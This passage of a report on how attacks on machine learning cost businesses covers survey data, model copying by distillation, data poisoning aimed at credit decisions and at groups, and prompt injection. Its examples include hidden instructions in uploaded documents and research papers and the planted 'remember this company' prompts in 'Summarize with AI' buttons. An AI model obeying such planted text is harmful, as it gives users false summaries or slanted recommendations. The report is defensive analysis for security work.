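The figures on generative AI given earlier come from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), which it produced with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services. The shares choosing data leaks and attackers' growing capabilities add up to 63%, so the question may have allowed only one answer, though the total does not prove it. If only one answer was allowed, the share choosing data leaks could have risen since the year before partly because the share choosing attackers' capabilities fell. The World Economic Forum itself describes a shift in attention towards the unintended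 exposure and misuse of sensitive data. As in the O'Reilly survey, much of the danger would come from a firm's own use of AI rather than from an attack on its models.

#### Where the executives are

None of these figures separates executives' fears from those of their staff. The Cloud Security Alliance describes its respondents only as IT and security professionals from organisations of various sizes and locations. Darktrace surveyed 1,540 people in 14 countries, and 29% of them were chief information officers, chief information security officers or other security executives, but its list of concerns pools everyone's answers. Darktrace does report some differences between countries. More than 70% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Brazil worried about data exposure, while those in Italy and the United Arab Emirates worried more about breaking regulations.

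Darktrace's description of its sample also contains mistakes. The shares for job roles add up to 112%, and most of the percentages in the chart of industries are identical to those in the list of concerns, which looks like a copying error. These mistakes do not affect the reported concerns, but they make it hard to tell whom the respondents represent. Even the executives in the sample work in IT or security, so we could not learn from their answers what a finance director or a head of lending fears most.

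### Security operations staff on language models

Interviews show differences between ranks better, though they cover far fewer people. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 people at 17 organisations who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor networks for attacks. They were seven analysts; nine engineers; three red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses; and six managers or chief information security officers.

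The interviewers asked participants to judge the impact and likelihood of five risks of using language models in this work. The risks were consequences rather than attack techniques, so the list is closer to a list of harms than those in most surveys. But all five can occur without an attacker, so the answers are mostly about safety rather than security.

| Risk | How participants judged it | What they feared |
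|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance on the model | Highest risk in almost all interviews | An analyst trusts a wrong answer and misses an attack |
| Hallucination (false or invented output) | Critical impact, according to a majority | Attackers stay in the network, or staff shut down a healthy server |
| Data leakage | High impact, but easy to prevent | Customer records, security logs or other sensitive data get out |
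| Model drift (performance that worsens over time) | Manageable | The model falls behind new kinds of attack |
| Bias | Ratings differed sharply | The model favours common threats over rare ones |

Over-reliance and hallucination both lead to wrong decisions, so these participants ranked wrong decisions above data breach, the reverse of the order in the surveys. This is largely because they spend their days deciding which alerts are real, and missing an attack does far more harm than raising a false alarm. Many therefore wanted the models to err towards false alarms.

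Asking about impact and likelihood separately also helps explain why data leakage did not rank first. The participants took its impact seriously, and all but one distrusted language model providers, but almost all thought that running a model on their own hardware would largely solve the problem. That may be too optimistic, since 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services.

Participants showed little interest in bias. Many dismissed it, and one said that a technical system is not biased unless someone builds the bias in. Those who took it seriously mostly feared that it would hide an attack. Participants had seen bias in practice only in phishing detection, where models flagged messages as malicious because of broken English or foreign-language patterns. Blocking honest email for these reasons is unfair to the sender, but participants discussed it mainly as an accuracy problem.

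Many participants brought up prompt injection and data poisoning without being asked. The red teamers worried most about models with powerful permissions, and one had found a badly configured Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, that gave access to all employees' salaries. An engineer judged the risk by exposure, rating it high for models open to the public and lower for those used only inside a company.

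In interviews by Thurner and colleagues, the differences between ranks concerned causes and responsibility more than the order of the harms, though the researchers caution that they did not design the study to compare roles. They accepted only people who had already used language models and found many of them through their own contacts. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so the first participants were judging much weaker models than the last. On data leakage, engineers feared that one customer's data would reach another, while managers worried about careless staff. One security chief said that employees forwarded data to their private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT. Managers also stressed the value of automation, while analysts insisted on checking the output by hand. Even so, it was mainly managers who asked who would be responsible for a mistake. Another security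 chief wondered how a customer would react to hearing that criminals had encrypted its files because a language model got something wrong.

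## How does a business lose intellectual property when its model is copied?

A business whose model is copied keeps the original but is no longer the only one that can use it, so it loses some of its lead over competitors. Respondents to the survey by Grosse and colleagues named this harm of model stealing more often than any other. How much the business loses depends on how good the copy is and how long the original would otherwise have stayed ahead.

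### How copying works

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) gathers 97 papers that introduce ways of stealing a model's behaviour. Nearly half concern image classifiers, but the price-comparison site could use the same basic method on the lender's scoring model. The copier trains its own model, called the substitute, on the original's answers, so it does not have to wait years to find out which borrowers repay.

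The number of queries needed depends on how much each answer reveals. If the lender's website shows only "approved" or "refused", the comparison site learns only which side of the cut-off a made-up application falls on. A score such as "7.3% probability of default" also shows how far the application is from the cut-off. Some services also explain which parts of the input mattered most, which reveals even more. Having realistic applications helps the copier too, though researchers have built substitute models without any real data. In the studies of image classifiers, copiers were allowed hundreds of thousands of queries or more.

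Researchers usually judge the result by accuracy and fidelity. If f is the original, f̂ the substitute, and y the true outcome for input x, then over N test cases:

- accuracy = (number of cases where f̂(x) = y) / N
- fidelity = (number of cases where f̂(x) = f(x)) / N

Suppose a lender's model gets 900 of 1,000 past applications with known outcomes right, a substitute gets 880 right, and the two agree on 950. The substitute's accuracy is 88%, and its fidelity to the original is 95%. It also repeats 85 of the original's 100 mistakes. A fraudster would value those mistakes more than accuracy, which is what a competing lender mostly cares about.

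A third measure, transferability, matters to the fraudster. It is the share of inputs crafted to fool the substitute that also fool the original. A faithful copy approximates the decision boundary, which separates the applications the lender approves from those it refuses. The fraudster can then practise evasion on the copy without the lender seeing the failed attempts.

The copier does not normally get the original's weights, the main kind of parameter in a neural network. The substitute has its own weights and often a different design. The copier also does not get the training data, the customers or the staff who know how to improve the model. When the economy changes, the lender can retrain on new repayment records, while the comparison site has to query the lender's model again.

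It is hard to say how many queries an attacker needs to copy a given model. Oliynyk and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the published attacks on image classifiers can be compared, because researchers made different assumptions about what the attacker knows.

For language models, training one model on another's outputs is usually called distillation. AI laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The most useful output is often the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese-language news report (许, 2026), describes a test of how much this reasoning helps, run by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. A model distilled from the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults to repair, compared with 71.8% when distilled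 from summaries of the reasoning. The extra detail therefore added 8.6 points. Calculating the total gain from copying would also require the model's score before distillation.

### When copying pays

Copying a model is cheaper than building one when nc + T < B, where n is the number of queries, c is the cost of each query, T is the cost of training the substitute, and B is the cost of independently building an equally good model. Suppose the comparison site sends the lender 200,000 made-up applications at 5 cents each and spends $90,000 on training, so the copy costs $100,000. If building its own model would cost $2 million, mostly for loan records, the site saves $1.9 million. A 10% chance of having to pay $5 million in damages would reduce the expected saving to $1.4 million.

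The lender's loss is a different amount. Say its model earns an extra $1 million a year because it judges borrowers better than competitors' models, and the lender expects competitors to catch up in two years. If the copy halves that extra profit from the start, the lender loses $1 million over those two years. The loss is the same whether the model cost $200,000 or $20 million, because that money is already spent.

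The cost of training a model does not measure what its owner loses when someone copies it. One of Grosse and colleagues' respondents took model stealing seriously because "it costs a lot of money to train giant networks", but another, who feared that competitors could "achieve our better results with minimum efforts", came closer to describing the loss. Training cost still matters, because a high cost makes copying more tempting and therefore more likely, and because a firm that expects rivals to copy its next model has less reason to pay for it.

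Some businesses have no such advantage to lose. Of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed, ten relied on machine learning services from cloud providers, and only two built their systems from scratch. If a firm rents a ready-made model, the provider owns most of the intellectual property in it.

### Queries, break-ins and insiders

A thief who takes the weights gets an exact copy without having to train a substitute. He can modify it and run it on his own hardware, where the owner cannot limit his queries or cut him off. An insider may take training code, chip designs and records of failed experiments. These stay useful longer than weights, which lose their value as better models come out, because they can help a competitor build the next model too. The survey by Grosse and colleagues described model stealing as copying through queries, so its results are weak evidence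 of how much practitioners fear theft of weights or theft by insiders.

In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working at Google, he had copied confidential files about the chips and software the company uses to train and run AI models. The files were plans for this infrastructure, not a finished model.

Weights have also leaked without a break-in. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA language model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta was not selling LLaMA and later published newer versions itself, so it lost control of the model but probably few sales. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI in 2023 and read employees' discussions of its technology on an internal forum, but had not reached the systems where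 the company builds its models.

Side-channel attacks fall between querying a model and breaking in. The attacker measures the power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing of the hardware that runs the model. Oliynyk and colleagues note that these attacks can reveal the model's exact design or weights.

### What AI laboratories allege

The best-documented disputes about copying a model by querying it are between American and Chinese AI companies. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). The memo also mentioned accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, according to a Reuters report in The News.

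That month, Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Google also said in February that Chinese companies were harvesting its intellectual property, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026).

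The alleged scale then grew. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) accused seven Chinese laboratories and gave these figures for five of them:

| Laboratory | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
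| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The daily averages, which assume that "May to July" means all three months, make DeepSeek look much closer to Alibaba than the totals do. The exchanges also served different purposes. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of one large batch to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if their own models had written them, which is closer to unlicensed resale than to copying, though they allegedly also saved some of the exchanges for training. The requests they sent to Anthropic included customers' confidential material, including live passwords, so forwarding them may also have caused data breaches.

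#### Allegation and finding

Anthropic has its own server records and says it traced requests through internet addresses, payment patterns and details matching the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies confirmed some of this. That is fairly good evidence of large-scale querying, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. A commentary published by Fudan University (2026) points out that the February announcement also argued for US controls on chip exports to China, a policy Anthropic had long supported.

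The US government made the same accusation in September, in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The advisory names six companies and says the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing. It is not a court's finding, and it contains at least one mistake. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates, in which case the advisory's dates are wrong.

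How much the copying contributed to the Chinese models is much less certain. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the distillation that it was the core of these companies' development. But the number of exchanges shows only how much a company collected, not how good its models would have been without them. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure was never a full account, since DeepSeek's own technical report says it excludes earlier research and experiments.

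ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred the Chinese company's researchers from copying competitors' models by distillation in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). If so, distillation mainly saves the copier time, and the owner loses the part of its lead that the copier makes up early.

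Anthropic made the "giant networks" argument on a national scale in a June letter to US lawmakers, quoted by Uren. The company said that Alibaba's campaign would turn hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors". The laboratories spent that money, but their loss is the business that goes to cheaper copies. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks the more useful question of how defensible a top model's lead is.

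The copier may also be a paying customer. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue, on trillions of tokens (units of text that models process), by turning distillers away. The prospect of losing such revenue gives a company with a weak lead a reason not to block them. Uren writes that Chinese customers can also buy access to Claude from unofficial resellers at 70% to 90% below the official price, and that some resellers sell logs of those conversations to model makers. Buying the logs lowers c in the formula above, because another customer has already paid for the answers.

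#### The response of governments

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China and other foreign actors of running distillation campaigns. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he warned that copied products could appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The government promised to share information, help develop good practice and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren was unimpressed, especially because the government promised only to explore the last of these. In June, the administration held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Osmonbekov adds that existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation.

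In the September advisory, the agencies recommend that American companies detect suspicious use, share intelligence, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers so that the copies turn out worse. The advisory imposes no penalties on Chinese companies. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%.

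China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless the day after the advisory and threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry was partly denying the claims and partly defending the practice. The charge of double standards has some force. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's complaint beside the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had sued it for using pirated copies of their books.

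### What the law protects

*License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, sorts the claims that a laboratory could bring against a distiller under US law into copyright, breach of contract, and a group of torts (civil wrongs) and other statutory claims. The copyright claim looks weak because copyright protects original works of human authorship, and a model's answer usually has no human author. Copyright also protects the way a work is expressed, not what a system does, so a substitute with its own code and parameters does not infringe merely by behaving like the original. Copying the owner's source code is much more likely to infringe. It is less clear whether copyright covers the model's weights, because an automatic calculation produces them.

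Contract law fits better. Anthropic's terms of service prohibit illicit distillation, so a customer who agrees to them and then distils the model has broken them. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. Anthropic says that SenseTime, one of the seven accused laboratories, bought conversations from outside vendors, and a buyer like that may never have agreed to the terms. Even when the copier is a direct customer, the model's owner has to identify the company behind the false name and find a court whose judgment that company will obey.

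Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Oliynyk and colleagues write that models have this protection. A leak may end the secrecy, but in the United States and the European Union the owner can still sue the person who took the model by improper means, so Oliynyk and colleagues go too far when they write that the owner has no legal means of protecting it. The law is strongest against burglars and dishonest employees because they use improper means.

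Copying a model through queries is harder to classify, because both legal systems generally let people take apart a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. A US appeals court considered a related question in 2020 in *Compulife v. Newman*. Anyone could look up a life insurance quote on Compulife's public website, but the defendants had used a bot to collect millions. The court held that this could amount to stealing the trade secret in the database behind the site. A lender could make a similar argument against the comparison site, and its case would be stronger if its terms banned automated copying and it had tried to enforce them.

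### Why some practitioners expected no loss

Many respondents in Grosse and colleagues' study thought model stealing was irrelevant. Seven said their models were not exposed to it, since outsiders could not query them. Others doubted that a copy would do any harm.

Three said their models did not last long enough to be worth stealing. One wrote that "previous models don't have much value" because the firm updates its model continuously. This argument works if the firm can replace its model faster than others can copy it. If the lender releases a new model every three months and the comparison site needs one month to copy it, the copy is up to date for two months out of three. Some copiers are quicker than that. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

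Another respondent argued that using the model "requires domain knowledge", so outsiders would probably misinterpret its results. This is reassuring about a random thief but not about a competitor, who has the same knowledge and the most to gain. Copying is less of a worry when a model suits only one firm, such as one that predicts breakdowns in a single factory's machines. One respondent said that the value of copying their firm's models "would be quite small for someone else".

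A few respondents said that their models would run on customers' devices, so a potential attacker would know the models anyway. The attacker would not need to query a model to copy it, but the business's loss would be no smaller, because a competitor who extracts the model from a device also gets its weights.

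## How do attacks produce wrong or biased decisions?

An attack on a model leads to a wrong decision only if the altered output changes what the business does. Businesses usually apply a rule to the output, such as a cut-off score, and sometimes have a person check the result before they act. An attack that costs one lender a great deal can therefore cost another almost nothing. If the wrong decisions mostly affect one group of people, the harm is also bias, though practitioners use "bias" to mean other things too.

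### From score to decision

Suppose the fictional lender refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 11%, and poisoned training data makes every estimate two percentage points too low. An applicant who should have scored 5% scores 3% and still gets a loan, and one who should have scored 30% scores 28% and is still refused. The decision changes only for people whose correct score is between 11% and 13%, so the damage depends on how many applicants are near the cut-off as well as on how far the scores move.

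A human check can stop a wrong decision, but only if it covers the cases that the attack affects. Checks meant for ordinary mistakes tend to cover the cases where those mistakes happen, so an attacker can target others. For example, if loan officers review only borderline applications, say those scoring between 9% and 13%, a fraudster who uses a backdoor to get a score of 2% will avoid review. Bieringer and colleagues found that three of the 15 practitioners they interviewed had people checking the system's work for reasons other than security. Two others realised that such checks also make attacks harder.

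Even a well-placed check fails if the person doing it trusts the model too much, which was the biggest worry of the security staff whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed. One machine learning engineer who spoke to Kumar and colleagues did not expect any system to be immune from spoofing, and asked, "If system is spoofed, what is the worst possible outcome?" At the lender, the answer depends more on the largest loan the system can pay out without a signature than on the model.

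### What the errors cost

The lender can go wrong by lending to someone who defaults or by refusing someone who would have repaid. The total cost is the number of each kind of error times what each one costs:

cost of errors = (bad loans × loss on each) + (good borrowers refused × profit lost on each)

Suppose a bad loan costs a lender $4,000 and turning away a good borrower costs it $500. The lender receives 100,000 applications a year, and the poisoning raises the share that end in a bad loan from 1.0% to 1.5%. The 500 extra bad loans cost the lender $2 million a year, assuming it refuses the same number of good borrowers as before.

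An extra 500 defaults may cost the lender less than $2 million overall. With these costs, a loan breaks even at a default risk of about 11%, so the lender put its cut-off there. If the poisoning only let in people with a 12% risk, the lender would have to approve about 4,170 of them to end up with 500 more defaults. The other 3,670 would repay and bring in about $1.8 million, reducing the net loss to about $165,000. To lose the full $2 million, the lender would have to approve 500 people who were bound to default, such as fraudsters who never meant to repay.

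The formula also uses an average cost for each kind of error, but an attacker can aim for the expensive ones. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a review of AI in finance, describes an experiment on models that forecast stock and futures prices. The researchers chose which training labels to change based on the financial damage the changes would cause. Changing 10% of the labels increased losses by more than 130%.

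### Many decisions or one

Poisoning changes the model, so it can affect every applicant until the lender notices and retrains on clean data. Noticing may take a long time, because borrowers usually default months after they get the money. The broker who supplied the false records does not have to apply for a loan or even know who benefits.

Crude poisoning tends to show up in tests. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports experiments with wrong labels on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. When 20% of the digits had wrong labels, the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple statistical model also common in credit scoring, fell by 7 percentage points. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost much less accuracy. But these models were tested on clean data. If the lender tests its model on records from the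 same dishonest broker, the false labels could make a poisoned model look accurate.

Evasion normally benefits only the person who crafted the input. An applicant who finds a job title that gets his loan approved costs the lender $4,000 if he defaults, and it would take 500 such defaults to match the damage from the poisoning.

A trick for evading a model may cause many wrong decisions if it spreads. One respondent to the survey by Grosse and colleagues had seen users test which comments triggered the firm's spam and abuse filters and then share what they learned. Another described job seekers who "spam to optimize their strategy for job search". A participant in the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues had seen common criminals, who had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning, commit "semi-automated fraud" through gaps in AI systems and the processes around them. A fraudster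 who can automate evasion could cause hundreds of bad loans without access to the training data.

### Instructions in the documents

Prompt injection can cause the same wrong decisions when a language model reads documents for the business. For example, a loan applicant may upload a bank statement with hidden instructions that make the language model write a false summary. Even if the scoring model works correctly and the loan officer reads the summary carefully, the officer can still approve a bad loan, because the false information entered the process before the officer's check.

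Academic reviewers sometimes use language models to assess papers. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions to these models in 17 research papers by authors at 14 institutions. Some were orders to give only a positive review, written in white text or tiny type that a human reader would miss. A company that screens CVs or supplier bids with a language model is vulnerable to the same trick.

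The risk grows when the model is an agent, meaning it can take actions such as sending emails or making payments. If the lender let an agent pay out small loans, the hidden instructions would trigger a payment without involving a loan officer. The loss from each document would still be limited to one loan, unless the agent could also change the cut-off or other customers' records.

#### Planted recommendations

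Microsoft (2026) documented a commercial use of prompt injection that can influence many later decisions. Companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that opened the visitor's AI assistant with a request for a summary already filled in. The request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Many assistants keep such notes between conversations, so the instruction could affect an answer weeks later.

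Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, mostly by looking at links in email traffic. One prompt instructed the assistant to treat a financial blog as the "go-to source" on cryptocurrency and finance. Others promoted a health service, an event-planning service and a security vendor. All the companies were real businesses, and some could have used a free software package that generates the buttons.

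Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning", but nobody tampers with training data, so it counts as prompt injection in this report. The victim, a firm that buys the wrong product after asking an assistant, is also unusual because it did not build the model and cannot inspect its training. However, it can usually read and delete what the assistant has stored.

Microsoft found attempts to influence purchases but does not show that any succeeded. For a purchase to change, someone has to click the button, the assistant has to store the instruction, and its answer to a later question has to sway the buyer. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud provider is hypothetical, and some of the tricks no longer worked on its own Copilot assistant. The findings do show that ordinary companies, not just criminals, are willing to try.

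#### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot aimed at young Americans, on 23 March 2016. Users soon discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to, and some organised to feed it racist and sexist messages. Tay also began to produce abusive replies of its own. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Two days later Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that the company had overlooked, but he did not explain what the vulnerability was.

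People usually classify the attack on Tay as poisoning because the chatbot was meant to learn from its conversations. When users told it to repeat their messages, the attack was closer to direct prompt injection, since Tay could repeat a message without having learned anything. In either case, nobody checked its output before it reached the public.

The financial technology company that told Kumar and colleagues it feared a similar attack also had customers' money at risk. If its product suggestions depend on clicks, a promoter with a few thousand fake accounts could make a bad fund look popular, and customers could wrongly decide to buy it.

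### What "bias" means

A model whose estimates are all two points too low is statistically biased because its errors point the same way, but it doesn't necessarily treat any group worse than another. If the good borrowers a model turns down come mainly from one district, the model is biased in the sense of unequal treatment, even if its average estimate across all applicants is right. An assistant that keeps recommending one company's product is slanted toward that company, which may harm competitors and buyers without disadvantaging any social group.

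Respondents to the survey by Grosse and colleagues may not all have been thinking of fairness when they mentioned bias. One wrote only that evasion "brings in bias", which could mean systematic error, unequal treatment or a slant. Each needs a different check. A lender can find systematic error by comparing predicted with actual defaults, and unequal treatment by comparing groups. Finding a slant in an assistant's answers requires the user to ask about products whose merits are already known.

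### Poisoning aimed at one group

Suppose 10,000 of the lender's 100,000 applicants live in one district, and the lender approves 60% of applications both there and elsewhere. A broker then supplies records that list many of the district's repaid loans as defaults. The lender's next model learns to associate living there with default, and the district's approval rate falls to 45% while the rate elsewhere stays at 60%. Leaving the address out of the data may not help much if the model can infer it from other details, such as the applicant's employer.

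The ratio of the two rates is now 45/60, or 0.75. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination in hiring, but it is not a legal test for lending. The district loses 1,500 approvals a year. Even if all 1,500 people would have repaid, the model's overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points, because they make up 1.5% of all applicants.

At $500 each, the lost profit on the 1,500 wrongly refused loans is $750,000. That is less than half the cost of the 500 bad loans, although the lender has wronged three times as many people. The cost formula leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant, unless the lender or, later, a court puts a price on it.

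*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) gives a general limit for this effect. If an attack affects only one class of cases, overall accuracy cannot fall by more than that class's share of the total. The paper's experiment used a model that identifies vehicles by sound, and trucks made up about 3% of the examples. Changing 48 training labels, 0.5% of the total, made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

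That is a little surprising, since misclassifying nearly all the trucks should have lowered accuracy by almost three points. The original model may have been poor at recognising trucks, or the poisoned one may have improved on other vehicles. An attack on a large group is also harder to hide within the limit. If half of the lender's applicants lived in the district, the same fall in approvals would cut accuracy by 7.5 points, which somebody would probably notice.

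#### An experiment on credit data

Researchers began designing poisoning attacks on fairness around 2020. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, showed that an attacker could prepare false records on a substitute model and then use them against the real one. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, suggested that an attacker might want to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair, or to profit from skewed loan decisions.

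Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, compared a new attack with the one by Mehrabi and colleagues on a well-known set of German credit records. They trained models on 800 people and tested them on another 200. The attacks added false records that tied the credit outcome to gender, so that the model would rely on gender and pay less attention to everything else. For each attack, they measured how much the gap between men and women in predicted outcomes grew:

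gap = |share of men with a given prediction − share of women with the same prediction|

The versions tested on logistic regression differ in how the researchers picked the final set of false records from 100 candidates.

| Attack | Change in gender gap (percentage points) | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Older attack, picked to make the gap large | +37.2 | −6.5 |
| Older attack, picked to keep accuracy high | −1.3 | +2.5 |
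| New attack, picked to balance both aims | +78.2 | −23.5 |

A gap of 78 points would do severe harm, and so would the loss of accuracy, which means 47 more mistakes among 200 people. Any lender that tested the model would hesitate to use it. The older attack is harder to spot because it adds only 13 mistakes, but the gap did not grow at all when the researchers chose its false records to preserve accuracy. Chan and Tong write that their attack often reduces accuracy only slightly more than earlier ones, which does not fit these figures well.

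The attacker also needed a lot of access. All three cases used as many false records as real ones, far more than a single broker could get past most lenders undetected. Chan and Tong seem to have treated bad credit as the favourable outcome in this dataset, but this does not change the size of the gap. The experiment shows that poisoning can make a credit model extremely unfair, but it is weak evidence that an attacker could do so unnoticed with a few records.

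*Fairis* (2026), which proposes a defence for models that several organisations train together, mentions an attack that increased the disparity between groups by 90%. This relative figure is hard to judge without the starting gap, because a gap of one point would grow to only 1.9.

Attacks on language models may need less poisoned data. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, made models refuse harmless requests about a chosen group while answering others normally. With 1% of the training data poisoned, a medical chatbot refused questions connected with one ethnic group, creating a 23-point gap in how often it answered. In a test of CV screening, the model refused to summarise CVs from graduates of a particular university. The system then rejected many of these CVs but selected identical ones that named another university, a gap of 27 points. The model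 produced no negative comments about the candidates, but the screening process treated a missing summary as a reason to reject them.

A business can detect these attacks by comparing outcomes between groups, if it knows which group each person belongs to. US lenders are generally not allowed to ask applicants for their race or sex, except for mortgages, so many lenders would have to estimate the groups from names and addresses.

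### Why practitioners seldom name bias

Bias was among the less common harms in Grosse and colleagues' survey, even though poisoning can cause it. One likely reason is that bias usually arises without an attacker. If a lender approved few people from a district in the past, it has few records of people there who repaid, and its model may keep refusing them. A firm that finds such a pattern will naturally suspect its old data before a broker. A fairness or legal team may then handle the problem, and a security survey would not pick it up. Kumar and colleagues' interviews excluded failures without an attacker.

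The rules that AI companies set for outside researchers give some support to this explanation. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined what 264 AI vendors accept as reports of security flaws. Only 48 vendors mentioned flaws specific to AI. Vendors accepted data poisoning in six of the seven cases where they mentioned it and prompt injection in 10 of 14, but harmful or insecure output in only 10 of 22 and hallucination in one of seven. According to Amazon's policy, some of these problems may be just "about responsible AI usage", with no clear effect on security.

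This evidence is indirect, because Piao and colleagues did not count bias separately. They also mention that vendors introduced rewards in 2024 for specific problems such as bias, so at least part of the industry treats bias as something for security researchers to report.

Many firms may also pay little attention to bias of any kind. Bieringer and colleagues asked their interviewees which goals were on their company's checklist for machine learning. Of the 14 who answered, 13 named performance, seven privacy, six security and only four fairness. The interviewees worked at small European companies, and some of those companies' products may not make decisions about people. But if a firm doesn't measure outcomes by group, an attack that harms one group could continue for years without anyone recognizing it as bias or as an attack.

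### Attacks that look like ordinary failures

Some practitioners also regard wrong outputs as an engineering problem. Six respondents to the survey by Grosse and colleagues considered evasion relevant but did not see it as a security issue, and one explained that "it may be a case of overfitting". A model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. For example, a lender's model might predict that anyone named Harriet will repay a loan because the three Harriets in its training data did.

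The respondent's answer was understandable, because overfitting does give an attacker more mistakes to exploit. If an applicant discovered the Harriet rule and applied under that name, they would be using an error caused by overfitting to carry out an evasion attack. But researchers can also fool models that do well on new examples, so good test results do not rule out evasion.

The lender can look for signs of intent, such as dozens of nearly identical applications submitted from one address, each with a different job title, until one succeeds. An engineer who sees only the final application will probably assume the error happened by chance. The engineer may then add training data or simplify the model, which could remove that weakness, but the applicant can go back to the website and search for another.

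## How much money do businesses lose to these attacks?

Nobody knows how much businesses lose to attacks on machine learning. Few public cases include a figure for the loss, and in the two largest the victims were government agencies. Surveys report much bigger losses, but they count many events that are not attacks on a model. In one survey, more than a quarter of organisations put the cost of their AI-related incidents above $1 million.

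### How an attack costs money

Fraud is the easiest loss to count, because each payment to a fraudster has a date and an amount. Extra spending also shows up on a bill. Many companies pay a provider for each request to a language model, so an attacker who gets into the account can run up charges. In 2023, a researcher used prompt injection on MathGPT, a public maths tool, to obtain its GPT-3 API key. He could have used up MathGPT's budget, according to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit still updates.

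Companies can roughly estimate the sales and staff time they lose to outages and repairs. Fines are more often public, but regulators usually fine a company for the breach, whatever technique the attacker used. Losses from customers leaving are the hardest to attribute to an attack, because customers seldom explain why they left. These losses are also a large part of the cost of data breaches in general. Detection, escalation and lost business together make up about 63% of the average cost, while legal fees, fines and notification make up a minority, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

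Even a direct loss can be hard to link to an attack. If the fictional lender's defaults rise, the cause could be poisoned records or a weaker economy. To separate the two, the lender would have to identify the false records, retrain its model without them, rescore the borrowers it approved, and count the defaults among those the new model would have refused. Until it does, it would record the loss as ordinary bad debt. The public record therefore probably overrepresents quick, visible thefts relative to slow damage to decisions.

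### Fraud against face recognition

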